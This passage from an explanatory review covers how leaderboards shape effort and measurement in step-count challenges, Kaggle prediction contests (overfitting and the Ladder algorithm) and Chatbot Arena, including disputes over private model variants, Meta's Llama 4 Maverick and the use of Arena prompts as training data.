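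The studies show little sign of physical harm, but they have little data on it. In the diabetes trial, one person in the collaboration group reported arthritic knee pain that may have been due to extra activity. None of the 87 people in the competition group reported such a problem, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The Fitbit and Argus studies had no injury data, so they cannot show whether the most eager competitors hurt themselves.

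Competing could also reduce sleep. Among the junior doctors, team competitions had no significant effect on sleep on average, but the estimated effect became less favourable by about two minutes a night with each week of the study, a statistically significant trend.

### Faked and uncounted steps

A person can add steps to a tracker without walking, for instance by shaking it. To discourage this, Lee and colleagues asked the teenagers to sign an oath to record their steps honestly, but did not check whether the oath worked.

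None of these studies measured how many steps were fake. In the Fitbit study, students could not type in false counts because the counts came straight from the device. Hydari and colleagues also had minute-by-minute heart-rate readings, which might have revealed thousands of steps by someone whose heart rate never rose. They used the readings only to tell whether students were wearing their trackers.

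That check was still useful because people can raise their counts without cheating or walking further, by wearing the tracker more. Joining a leaderboard had no significant effect on how much students wore their Fitbits, and the estimated effect on steps was at least as large among those who wore them most of the time. In the South Carolina trial, by contrast, people on the competing teams wore their trackers on slightly more days.

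The South Carolina researchers also measured walking with a separate motion sensor, which participants wore on the hip for a week before the programme and a week immediately after it. Its readings did not count towards the leaderboard, so nobody could gain by inflating them. By this measure, steps had not increased significantly more on the competing teams than on the others. The contest had ended by the second reading, so people may have slowed down, and the result doesn't show that anybody cheated. To check for faked steps, researchers could ask people to wear the second sensor during the contest.

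## Public leaderboards in Kaggle prediction contests

Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, ranks people by accuracy, whereas a step-counting app ranks them by effort. Kaggle also scores every entry on a second set of data that stays hidden until the contest ends, so researchers can measure quality separately from the public ranking.

### How a contest works

The sponsor of a contest, such as an insurance company, provides training data that include the answers, for example which customers made a claim, and test data that leave them out. Contestants build a model with the training data, use it to predict the missing answers and upload their predictions. They can submit as often as the rules allow until the deadline, typically about three months after the start.

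Kaggle divides the test data into two parts and does not tell contestants which rows belong to which. It immediately gives each submission a public score, based on the first part. The public leaderboard shows each contestant's highest public score (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). Kaggle reveals the private scores, based on the second part, only after the deadline, and these alone decide who wins. In the two-year Heritage Health Prize, the public scores used 30% of the test data and the private scores used the other 70%.

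Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 Kaggle contests with an average of 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000. Public and private scores had a 0.99 correlation, but the rankings still changed at the end. The team at the top of the public leaderboard won only 29 of the contests, and one winner had been 54th on it. When many teams have nearly the same score, a tiny difference between the public and private data can move a team many places.

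Teams were more likely to stop submitting when they fell behind. For each standard deviation between a team's latest score and the best score so far, the chance that the team never submitted again rose by 2.8 percentage points. But falling behind made almost no difference among teams that reached the top quarter of scores.

Lemus and Marshall also found that just after someone clearly beat the previous best score, submissions fell by about 2% overall, but teams that eventually finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more. The 5% figure may exaggerate how much strong teams respond to a challenge, because teams that work harder after a setback are more likely to finish in the top ten.

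### Simulating contests without a leaderboard

All 57 contests had a public leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall had no contests without one to compare them with. They instead built a model of how contestants decide when to stop, estimated it from the real contests, and used it to simulate the same contests without a leaderboard.

In the model, a player who has just made a submission learns how much the next one would cost in time and trouble. The player then either starts work on it or quits for good. In simplified notation, the player continues if

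c ≤ W(continue) − W(quit)

Here *c* is the cost of the next submission, and W is the player's expected winnings minus the cost of any later submissions. Each contest has two types of player, and the stronger type tends to score higher. Lemus and Marshall estimate that the average submission cost the player about $171.

A leaderboard lets players respond to their rivals' scores, which they would otherwise have to guess. Suppose a player has a score of 80 and thinks it will probably win. Without a leaderboard, they stop. If a leaderboard shows a rival on 82, they may carry on. But if it shows a rival on 95, they may give up, even though they would have kept trying with a score of 60 if they couldn't see the other scores.

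In the model, the first effect is usually larger. A leaderboard raises the number of submissions by 21% on average and the best score by 1.7%. Stronger players account for the increase and weaker players seem to submit less, but neither estimate is significant at the 5% level. In about a fifth of the contests, the leaderboard lowers the best score.

The leaderboard helps more when submissions take a lot of effort relative to the prize. Players will make another attempt whatever their rivals have done if it takes almost no effort, but they benefit from knowing whether it is worthwhile before spending a week on it. The leaderboard also helps more when strong players' scores vary a lot, because the lead changes often and a player who is behind still has a reasonable chance.

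The 1.7% improvement comes from strong players submitting more often, not from anyone writing better models. The simulated players don't learn, so each submission is a new draw from the same range of scores. More draws tend to raise the best score, just as eight forum answers are more likely than four to include an excellent one. Real contestants do seem to learn a little, since their later submissions score slightly higher, so the simulation may miss some of the benefit of staying in the contest longer.

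Lemus and Marshall's model may also miss some of the harm. They estimated it only from teams in the top quarter of scores, which leaves out most of the people a leaderboard would be likely to discourage. They also assumed that the same people enter with or without a leaderboard. A sponsor who wants one excellent prediction model may not care about weaker teams, but a teacher running a class contest probably should.

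### Forty-four student contests

Lemus and Marshall then ran a randomised trial, which does not depend on the assumptions of the model. They recruited 220 students at the University of Illinois and randomly divided them into 44 contests of five. The contests ran on Kaggle for ten days, with the same simple prediction problem and a $50 gift card for each winner. Each student could submit up to ten times a day. Half the contests, chosen at random, had a public leaderboard.

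| Average per contest | With leaderboard | Without leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Students who submitted at least once | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Submissions | 39.5 | 7.8 |
| Best score | 0.221 | 0.164 |

*The last two rows follow from the published averages and differences, assuming 22 contests of each kind.*

The contests without a leaderboard had about 32 fewer submissions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 to 45. Their best score was 0.057 lower, or 30% of the average across all contests. That estimate is less precise, and the true difference could be from about 7% to 52% of the average. The number of students who took part was not significantly different, so the leaderboard mainly affected how long they kept submitting. Participants submitted about 11 times each with a leaderboard and 2.4 times without one.

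This effect is very large, but much of it may have nothing to do with rivals. Students in the contests without a leaderboard got no feedback, not even their own scores. A student who doesn't know whether their first set of predictions was any good has little reason to upload a second. They also can't tell whether a change to their model helped, or whether they made a mistake in the file. The trial shows that a leaderboard is much better than no feedback, but not whether students would have done just as well with private scores.

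For the same reason, the trial does not really confirm the model. In the simulated contests without a leaderboard, players still see their own scores, so the 21% estimates the effect of seeing rivals' scores alone, while the trial measures the combined effect of seeing rivals' scores and one's own. Seeing one's own score could account for most of the difference in the trial, so the results could look the same even if the ranking had no effect.

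Gross (2017), in *Performance feedback in competitive product development*, studied 4,294 commercial logo design contests and found that feedback reduced participation but improved the quality of later submissions. Its effect on the amount of high-quality work was ambiguous.

### Seeing only the rivals' scores change

An experiment at Purdue University separates the effect of seeing the leading score from the effect of seeing one's own. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, had 96 students play short contests against each other in pairs. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $1 for a random score, usually low but occasionally very high. The player with the highest score at the end won $10. Players always saw their own scores, and in eight of the 16 contests they also saw the highest score so far.

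| | Own score only | Own score and leader's score |
|---|---|---|
| Draws per contest, two players | 8.50 | 7.54 |
| Draws per contest, four players | 18.83 | 14.93 |

In two-player contests, the leaderboard reduced the number of draws by 11%. The researchers repeated the experiment with 172 other students, who competed for $30 in groups of four, and found a reduction of 21%. Both reductions were statistically significant. The winning score in the two-player contests was also significantly lower with the leaderboard.

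Leaders cut back more than followers did. In the sixth round, when the leading score was 15 or less, 21% of leaders paid for another draw, compared with 48% of followers. When it was above 15, only 4% of leaders and 37% of followers did. A high leading score discouraged leaders because they were already likely to win, and followers because they were unlikely to catch up. Without a leaderboard, neither knew this, so both kept paying.

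The length of the contest may explain why this result seems to contradict Lemus and Marshall's model. Hudja and colleagues show mathematically that a leaderboard can reduce effort when few rounds remain to overtake the leader, and that this prediction reverses if the contest is long enough. A Kaggle contestant may have months and hundreds of attempts. The Purdue experiment also made all players equally able, and they could not improve their next draw by thinking harder. The experiment better isolates the effect of seeing rivals' scores, but Lemus and Marshall's contests are closer to real data science.

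### Which contestants give up

Neither of these experiments can show how a contestant's ability affects their response to competition. The best evidence comes from TopCoder, a programming contest site that randomly assigned contestants to separate "rooms" of up to 20. In each room, contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and the top two won money.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, analysed 755 of these contests with 2,775 contestants. In rooms with more contestants, most scored lower, the least skilled scored about the same, and the most skilled scored higher. Only about 5% of observations came from contestants skilled enough to benefit.

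The researchers had predicted this pattern. A weak programmer has hardly any chance of a prize either way, so an extra rival gives them little reason to change how hard they try. A programmer of average ability is likely to be about as good as the extra rival, which makes effort less worthwhile. The best programmer can usually beat the others comfortably but has to work a bit harder to stay ahead of a larger group.

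Whether a larger contest is better therefore depends on how the organiser measures quality. In a simulation based on their estimates, Boudreau and colleagues increased the number of contestants per room from 14 to 25 while keeping the prizes the same. The average score fell by 41 points, but the maximum rose by 386. These figures are uncertain because real rooms had only 15 to 20 people. Everyone could see a scoreboard and their rivals' skill ratings, so the study measures the effect of more rivals rather than the effect of a leaderboard.

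It also matters who competitors face. In *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025), a study of 16,846 programmers, those placed by chance against people they had a history of rivalry with performed better on average. Skilled programmers benefited more, while less skilled ones did worse.

These results are nearly the opposite of those for Fitbit leaderboards, where the least active students gained most and the most active cut back. Kaggle's prizes may explain the difference. A programmer with no chance of winning gets little from trying harder, but someone who walks an extra mile benefits from the exercise even in last place.

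Awarding some of the prize money early can keep people going. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, tested this in another randomised trial, with students in groups of up to five. In some groups, the final leader received the whole prize. In others, 30% went either to whoever was leading two days before the end or to the first student to pass a milestone score. The milestone prize significantly improved the best submission. It works rather like a badge that only one person can win, since students have a fixed target and don't have to worry about being overtaken later. But early prizes can backfire if they raise scores so quickly that others give up.

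### Fitting the public test data

Contestants who submit repeatedly can raise their public scores without improving their models. This is a form of overfitting, which means fitting a model to accidental features of particular data that will not recur in new data.

Contestants can overfit the public test data without ever seeing the answers, because each score reveals a little about the answers. For example, if a public test has five yes-or-no questions, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject can submit random guesses until three entries have each got three questions right. They can then combine those entries into a new one, choosing for each question the answer that appears in at least two of the three.

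| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Entry A | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Entry B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Entry C | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Majority answer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

The public score has gone from 60% to 80%. This example is lucky, since three such entries would combine to about 65% on average, but the contestant can keep adding entries. The combined entry is still a random guess on the private questions, so it will get about half of them right.

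Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analysed this method for public tests of any size. If the public test has *n* answers and the contestant makes *k* submissions, the public score can exceed the true one by an amount proportional to √(k/n). Honest bad luck is much less of a problem. If a contestant writes all *k* submissions before seeing any scores, the probability that at least one public score is wrong by more than ε is at most

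2k · exp(−2ε²n)

For a given probability, ε then grows only with the square root of the logarithm of *k*. A rough calculation for a public test with 4,000 answers shows how much the feedback matters:

| Submissions | Largest error if written in advance (95% confidence) | Public score from combining random guesses | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 54% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | 61% | 50% |
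| 10,000 | 4.0 points | 81% | 50% |

The busiest team in Lemus and Marshall's 57 contests made 665 submissions, far fewer than 10,000 but enough to reach about 59% by this method. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, which slows the method down. It also rounds scores to about five decimal places, but this makes no practical difference. Blum and Hardt show that the method still works with errors of up to 1/√n, or about 0.016 for 4,000 answers.

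Few contestants would submit random guesses, but they can overfit in the same way by trying hundreds of small changes to their model and keeping those that raise the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one team in the Higgs Boson contest, in which contestants had to pick out signs of a subatomic particle. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to improve its score. It finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. Placing eighth out of almost 2,000 shows that the team had also built a good model.

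Since the private scores decide the prizes, overfitting usually hurts the contestant who does it. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) warns that somebody might overfit deliberately, using the inflated score to discourage others from making a final submission. This could work if teams are more likely to quit when they seem far behind. The public leaderboard would then reduce effort because of a score that did not reflect real progress.

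### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, is to show contestants a new score only when they have clearly beaten their old one. The organiser chooses a margin, η, and the algorithm does the following for each contestant:

1. Start with no best score.
2. When a submission arrives, calculate its error rate on the public test data.
3. If this is lower than the displayed error rate by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new best.
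4. Otherwise, display the old best again and reveal nothing else about the submission.

With a margin of one percentage point, five submissions might go as follows:

| Submission | Actual public error | Needed for a new score | Displayed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | Anything | 20% |
| 2 | 19.6% | Below 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.7% | Below 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 18.4% | Below 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 17.8% | Below 18% | 18% |

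The contestant never learns that one submission was slightly better than the one before, so they cannot collect many tiny, possibly accidental gains. A one-point margin allows them only about 100 improvements, however many times they submit, because the error rate cannot fall below zero.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the displayed best score is at most proportional to

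(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 makes little difference. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a multiple of √(log(k)/n), which leaves some room for a better algorithm.

The guarantee is weak for contests of a realistic size. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 public answers, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the displayed error rate is within about 22 percentage points of the true one. Combining random guesses on an ordinary leaderboard would inflate the score by only about 11 points. The formula shows how slowly the worst-case error grows, but the argument for using the Ladder in a real contest has to rest on tests.

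For these tests, Blum and Hardt used a version of the Ladder that calculates the required margin for each submission. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each test question and requires an improvement of more than *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. Two very similar models differ on few questions, so the required margin is small. In a simulation with 4,000 public answers, combining random guesses quickly inflated scores on an ordinary leaderboard but had only a small effect on the Ladder, even after the researchers adapted the attack to it.

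Blum and Hardt then used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboards for a real Kaggle contest about photo quality, which had 1,785 valid submissions. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few changes of place in the top ten. This shows that the Ladder would have done little harm there, but also little good, because contestants had hardly overfitted. The changes of place did not mean much, since only two of the next nine public entries differed significantly from the top one on the private data.

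Contestants can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require about ten times as much. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* also reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting on the Ladder when the public test is small, which is when organisers most need protection.

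The Ladder might also affect effort. A contestant who makes a small but real improvement sees the same score and may conclude that they are not making progress. Or they may stop adjusting settings and look for a better approach. Blum and Hardt raise this second possibility but did not test it, since they applied the Ladder only to existing submissions.

### Overfitting in real contests

The largest study of overfitting on Kaggle, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests (sorting things into categories), each with at least 1,000 submissions. If contestants had overfitted badly, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled.

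This rarely happened. In the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, private scores generally rose along with public ones, even in a contest with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, it usually inflated public scores by less than one percentage point. In an insurance contest run by Allstate, for example, the best submissions got about 55% of the answers right, and their public scores were about a point too high.

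Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps, but their data was unusual. One had only 90 public test examples, and two had private tests of 100 and 209 examples. A fourth had about 4,000 examples, but all were brain recordings from the same seven people. In the fifth, the public and private data differed systematically, so even a contestant who made a single submission could have received two very different scores. Based on the accuracy contests, Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

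A more sensitive test did find signs of overfitting. Many contests had more large gaps than would be expected by chance if Kaggle had divided the test data at random. In the four biggest contests, these gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as would happen if contestants gradually fitted their models to the public data. But many contestants use the same software and make the same mistakes, so one accidental difference between the two parts of the data can affect hundreds of submissions at once. With very large test sets, a gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter.

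Repeated submission probably did little damage in these contests, for two likely reasons. Blum and Hardt point out that contestants who pay attention only to submissions that score well above their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Kaggle's contestants also know that the prizes depend on the hidden data, so they have good reason not to trust small gains in their public scores. The second reason would not apply to a leaderboard where the public score is the one that counts. A competitor there could benefit from choosing the best of many private versions, as an AI developer might on Chatbot Arena.

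Later evidence is thinner. *MS MARCO* (2021) examined a leaderboard for systems that rank documents in response to search queries. The researchers tested the submissions on 45 private queries as well as the 5,793 public ones. On the private queries, the system at the top of the public leaderboard came third or fourth on average, depending on the measure. That may indicate slight overfitting, but with only 45 queries, the best system could easily drop a few places by chance.

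*Kaggle Chronicles* compares public and private scores over time in recent contests and in those with the largest average gaps between the two scores. A large gap alone does not show that contestants overfitted, because it can also come from a small test set or an uneven split of the data, as it did in the outliers that Roelofs and colleagues found.

A model with a good private score may still not be useful. The public and private data usually come from the same source, so a model that predicts last year's insurance claims well on both may fail on next year's customers. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that such changes in the data are a more pressing problem than repeated use of a test. A hidden test also fails to reveal contamination if the model was trained on the hidden answers as well as the public ones.

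## Chatbot Arena, where users vote on AI models

Kaggle's prizes depend on hidden data, so contestants who overfit the public leaderboard usually hurt their own chances. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by the votes of users, who compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. It has no hidden data or answer key, so a developer who finds a way to win votes without building a better model can keep the higher ranking.

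Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" for AI models on their 2024 conference poster for *Chatbot Arena*. If they are right, ranking models by user votes is almost the same as ranking them by quality. But people also ask AI models for facts, legal information and working code, and a wrong answer can satisfy them until somebody checks it.

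### From votes to ratings

A user who can't choose between the two anonymous answers can declare a tie. Arena calls each comparison a battle. It could rank models by the share of battles they win, but a model that happened to face weak opponents would then look stronger than it was. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. This gives each AI model *i* a positive strength, π, and assumes that

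P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If model A beats model B in 60% of battles, the odds are 60 to 40, so A has 1.5 times the strength of B. If B also beats C in 60% of battles, A has 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the strength of C and should beat it in 2.25/3.25 = 69% of battles, even if the two have never been compared. With hundreds of models, a computer searches for the strengths that make all the votes together most probable.

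Ratings of this kind usually appear on a logarithmic scale, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength. If one model beats another with probability *p*, the gap between them is

400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026, the first-placed model on Arena had a 58% win rate against the twentieth. That equals a gap of about 56 points (400 × log₁₀(0.58/0.42)), or an average of about three points between neighbouring models in the top 20. A model with a three-point lead wins about 50.4% of battles, too small a difference from an even split for a user to notice.

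Luck can easily produce a gap of that size. A win rate near 50% based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Each percentage point is worth about seven rating points, so the standard error of the rating is a little over six points, or two places in the top 20. This rough figure ignores ties and treats the opponents' ratings as exact.

Arena wrote in November 2025 that it had always published confidence intervals with its ratings and shown the ties they imply. A few months later, Hays and colleagues noted that Arena did not allow ties in the ranks themselves, which means one model has to be ranked first even if the votes can't separate the top few.

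### The best of 27 variants

AI developers can also test unreleased models on Arena under invented names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers used this option. The researchers compiled records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a random sample of battles in early 2025 to look for unreleased models.

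Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, its new family of models. Google had ten during the same period, and the researchers found none from academic labs. Meta had 43 in total when Arena's leaderboard for questions about images is included. Developers did not have to release all of these variants or publish their scores.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes with Meta and Google and enters its models on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. The connection is a reason for caution, particularly where the paper discusses fairness, but anyone can check the argument about private variants with some arithmetic.

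Suppose a developer tests *N* variants that are all equally good, then publishes only the one with the highest rating. Each rating is the true one plus a random error. The chance that any one rating is less than *x* standard errors too high is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that this is true of all of them is Φ(x) multiplied by itself *N* times. For two standard errors and 27 variants,

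1 − 0.97725²⁷ ≈ 0.46

so there is a 46% chance that at least one variant's rating is more than two standard errors too high. To find the average error of the best one, we weight each possible error by its probability density, where φ is the density of the normal distribution:

average error of the best = σ × ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

Here σ is the standard error of a single rating. For 27 variants, the integral comes to 2.0, so the published rating will be about two standard errors too high on average.

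| Equally good variants tested | Expected error of the best, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

*The points assume that each variant faces opponents of about its own strength.*

The error in a developer's score averages zero if it enters only one model, so rivals that test several variants and publish only the best score have an unfair advantage. At three points per place, 13 extra points would move a model up about four places near the top. The first few extra variants help most, and going from 27 to 50 adds almost nothing.

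Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that the copies were the same. One got 1,052 points and the other 1,069, and four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

### Arena's reply

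LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their ratings did not really differ. This is correct, since the margins were about 20 points either way, and two identical models with margins that wide would differ by at least 17 points roughly a quarter of the time. But this supports Singh and colleagues' argument. The copies were identical, so the whole gap was due to chance, and a developer who published only the higher rating would have gained from it.

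The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. In Singh and colleagues' paper, the summary of the simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily, and estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 points for that case, though the figure would be somewhat lower if ties were included.

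LMArena's estimate is therefore much closer to the truth for equally good variants. Ten variants would yield a gain of 100 points only if their measured ratings had a standard deviation of about 65 points, ten times what chance produces after 3,000 votes. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants.

Real variants do differ, as the two versions of the larger Cohere model probably did. LMArena argues that finding the best one is a benefit of testing, since a good benchmark should help developers choose. This is partly right, because a developer who tests ten versions and releases the one users like best has given users something they prefer. But this method favors developers with the staff and computing power to make ten versions, and it selects only for winning votes.

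LMArena also denies having a secret policy. It says that it published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025. It also says it has always published scores only for publicly available models, and in an early reply to the paper it presented this rule as a safeguard against developers reporting their highest test score. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed with this reply. He thought it missed the point, because publishing only the released model's score creates the bias if a developer can look at dozens of scores before deciding which model to release.

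Fresh votes are a better safeguard, because a variant that scored well by luck is unlikely to be as lucky again. Before the dispute, Arena announced a tested model's rating once the model had 2,000 votes, including those cast during testing. LMArena then promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as "provisional" until users had cast another 2,000 votes after release.

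With 2,000 votes each, the best of 27 equal variants would start with a score about 16 points too high. If Arena pools the old and new votes, another 2,000 would halve the error to about eight points, and roughly 12,000 more after that would bring it below two. A developer who tested exactly ten variants would avoid the "provisional" label and still start with an advantage of about 12 points. Arena could eliminate the bias by discarding the votes from testing. Singh and colleagues suggested stricter rules that would limit testing to perhaps three variants at a time and permanently publish every score.

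The number of variants is also one of the few visible signs of how much effort developers put into the leaderboard. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google took it back with another model a day later. Singh and colleagues think a company could hardly do this without testing several versions at once. The leaderboard may well have encouraged this activity, but nobody has observed the same companies without the leaderboard, so we don't know how much they would have done anyway.

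### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, and one of its models, Maverick, immediately ranked second on Arena. Users were confused, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, because they found it worse than some models ranked below it. They were using a different model from the one on Arena, which was an experimental version that Meta had "optimized for conversationality".

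In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to Chatbot Arena, and said it was updating its policies.

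Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data to AI developers, says that when asked the time, the customised model answered with bullet points, bold text and emojis but did not give the time.

Selective disclosure and customisation are separate problems, although Meta's 27 variants may have involved both. When a developer publishes only its best score, any luck in that score fades as new votes come in. A model that Meta built to please voters will keep its rating however many people vote, because they prefer its answers. Arena can require that the ranked model be the one people can use, which would have prevented most of the confusion over Maverick. Developers could still release a model that is good at pleasing voters and worse at other things.

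### Arena's prompts as training data

Knowing what Arena's users ask helps developers customise models for it. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model, so developers whose models appear more often get more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

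LMArena disputes how the paper presents open models' share, and puts it at 40.9%. But the paper's two categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total. They differ mainly on whether to count downloadable models from large companies, such as Llama, with the fully open ones.

Some models also appeared far more often than others. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka, a smaller company. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users enjoy the site more that way. This is a sensible way to run a website, but it gives the developers of the top models the most information about how to keep their rank.

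Old prompts are useful because users send some of them again. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. Arena's users also favor some topics over others. In a public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

To see how much data from Arena could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model for the same length of time, with zero, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and had another AI model judge whether each answer was better than that of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

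| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, as we would expect if the model had been tuned to the metric. The gain in win rate equals about 200 points on the Elo scale.

This result doesn't show that a developer could gain 200 points on Arena. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge rather than by human votes. The researchers also started with a model trained without Arena examples, while a leading developer probably has plenty of similar data from its own users.

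The MMLU result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Practice at answering open questions probably wouldn't teach a model more history or chemistry, so its MMLU score could stay flat even if it got better at conversation. A more informative test would have used open-ended prompts from people who had never visited Arena. If the model had improved on those as well, its users would have benefited.

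Arena has since provided evidence from human voters. In October 2026, its researchers reported training FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, on five million of the site's votes, combined with scores for meeting explicit criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's live ranking of image generators. So a developer with enough voting data can get close to the top of a ranking based on real votes, at least for images. People may have liked the new images better, which is the improvement that matters most for pictures, but we can't assume that an answer to a medical question is better because people prefer it.

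### Retired models

A rating can also become misleading even if the model hasn't changed, because Arena's mix of prompts shifts over time. For example, the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian would benefit from this shift only if Arena still included it in battles.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and 88% or 89% of open ones. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, removing one model before the mix of tasks changed altered the order of the others. The simulation did not measure how many of Arena's real rankings are wrong. LMArena agreed to mark clearly which models it had retired.

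### Entering copies of the same model

Even without private testing, a developer can benefit from luck by publicly entering several copies of a model. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, and so another chance of a high rating, and people mostly remember a company's best result. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery ticket effect.

In the simplest case, ten developers each enter one equally good model, and each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, it owns five of the 14 models on the list, so its chance rises to 36% even though no model has improved.

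Each copy also battles everyone else's models, which slightly changes all the ratings and can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that this second effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. An extra copy then benefits the developer if the model has a reasonable chance of coming first in some ranking the developer cares about and isn't already certain to win. That ranking could be a narrower one, such as that of open-weight or cheap models. Their proof assumes that voters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the problem comes from the limited number of votes and would exist even with ideal voters.

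To estimate the effect in practice, they took Arena's published ratings from 1 January 2026, treated them as true and simulated new votes. With one extra copy, some models gained about eight places on average in the rankings for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models. The gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, which has more votes. Models in a crowded part of the table benefited most, because a few extra points took them past several other models, while the very best and very worst models gained little.

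Arena could ban copies, but it would struggle to enforce the ban. It can't inspect the inner workings of a proprietary model, and a developer could make two copies slightly different. Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank, which does not need to detect copies at all. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models along with the models themselves. Arena calculates ratings in the usual way, then lowers some of them:

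corrected rating of a model = the lowest rating among that model and all models its developer ranked above it

For example, a developer enters two copies of a model whose true rating is 1,400 and ranks copy A above copy B. By chance, the votes give one copy a rating of 1,410 and the other 1,390.

| | Copy A's rating | Copy B's rating | Developer's best rating now | Best under You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
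| A is lucky | 1,410 | 1,390 | 1,410 | 1,410 |
| B is lucky | 1,390 | 1,410 | 1,410 | 1,390 |
| Average | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,410 | 1,400 |

Under the present system, the developer gets a rating of 1,410 whichever copy is lucky. Under the proposal, B can never finish above A, so the developer's best rating is always A's, the same as if it had entered A alone. To be sure of getting 1,410, the developer would have to pick the lucky copy before anyone votes, which it can't do.

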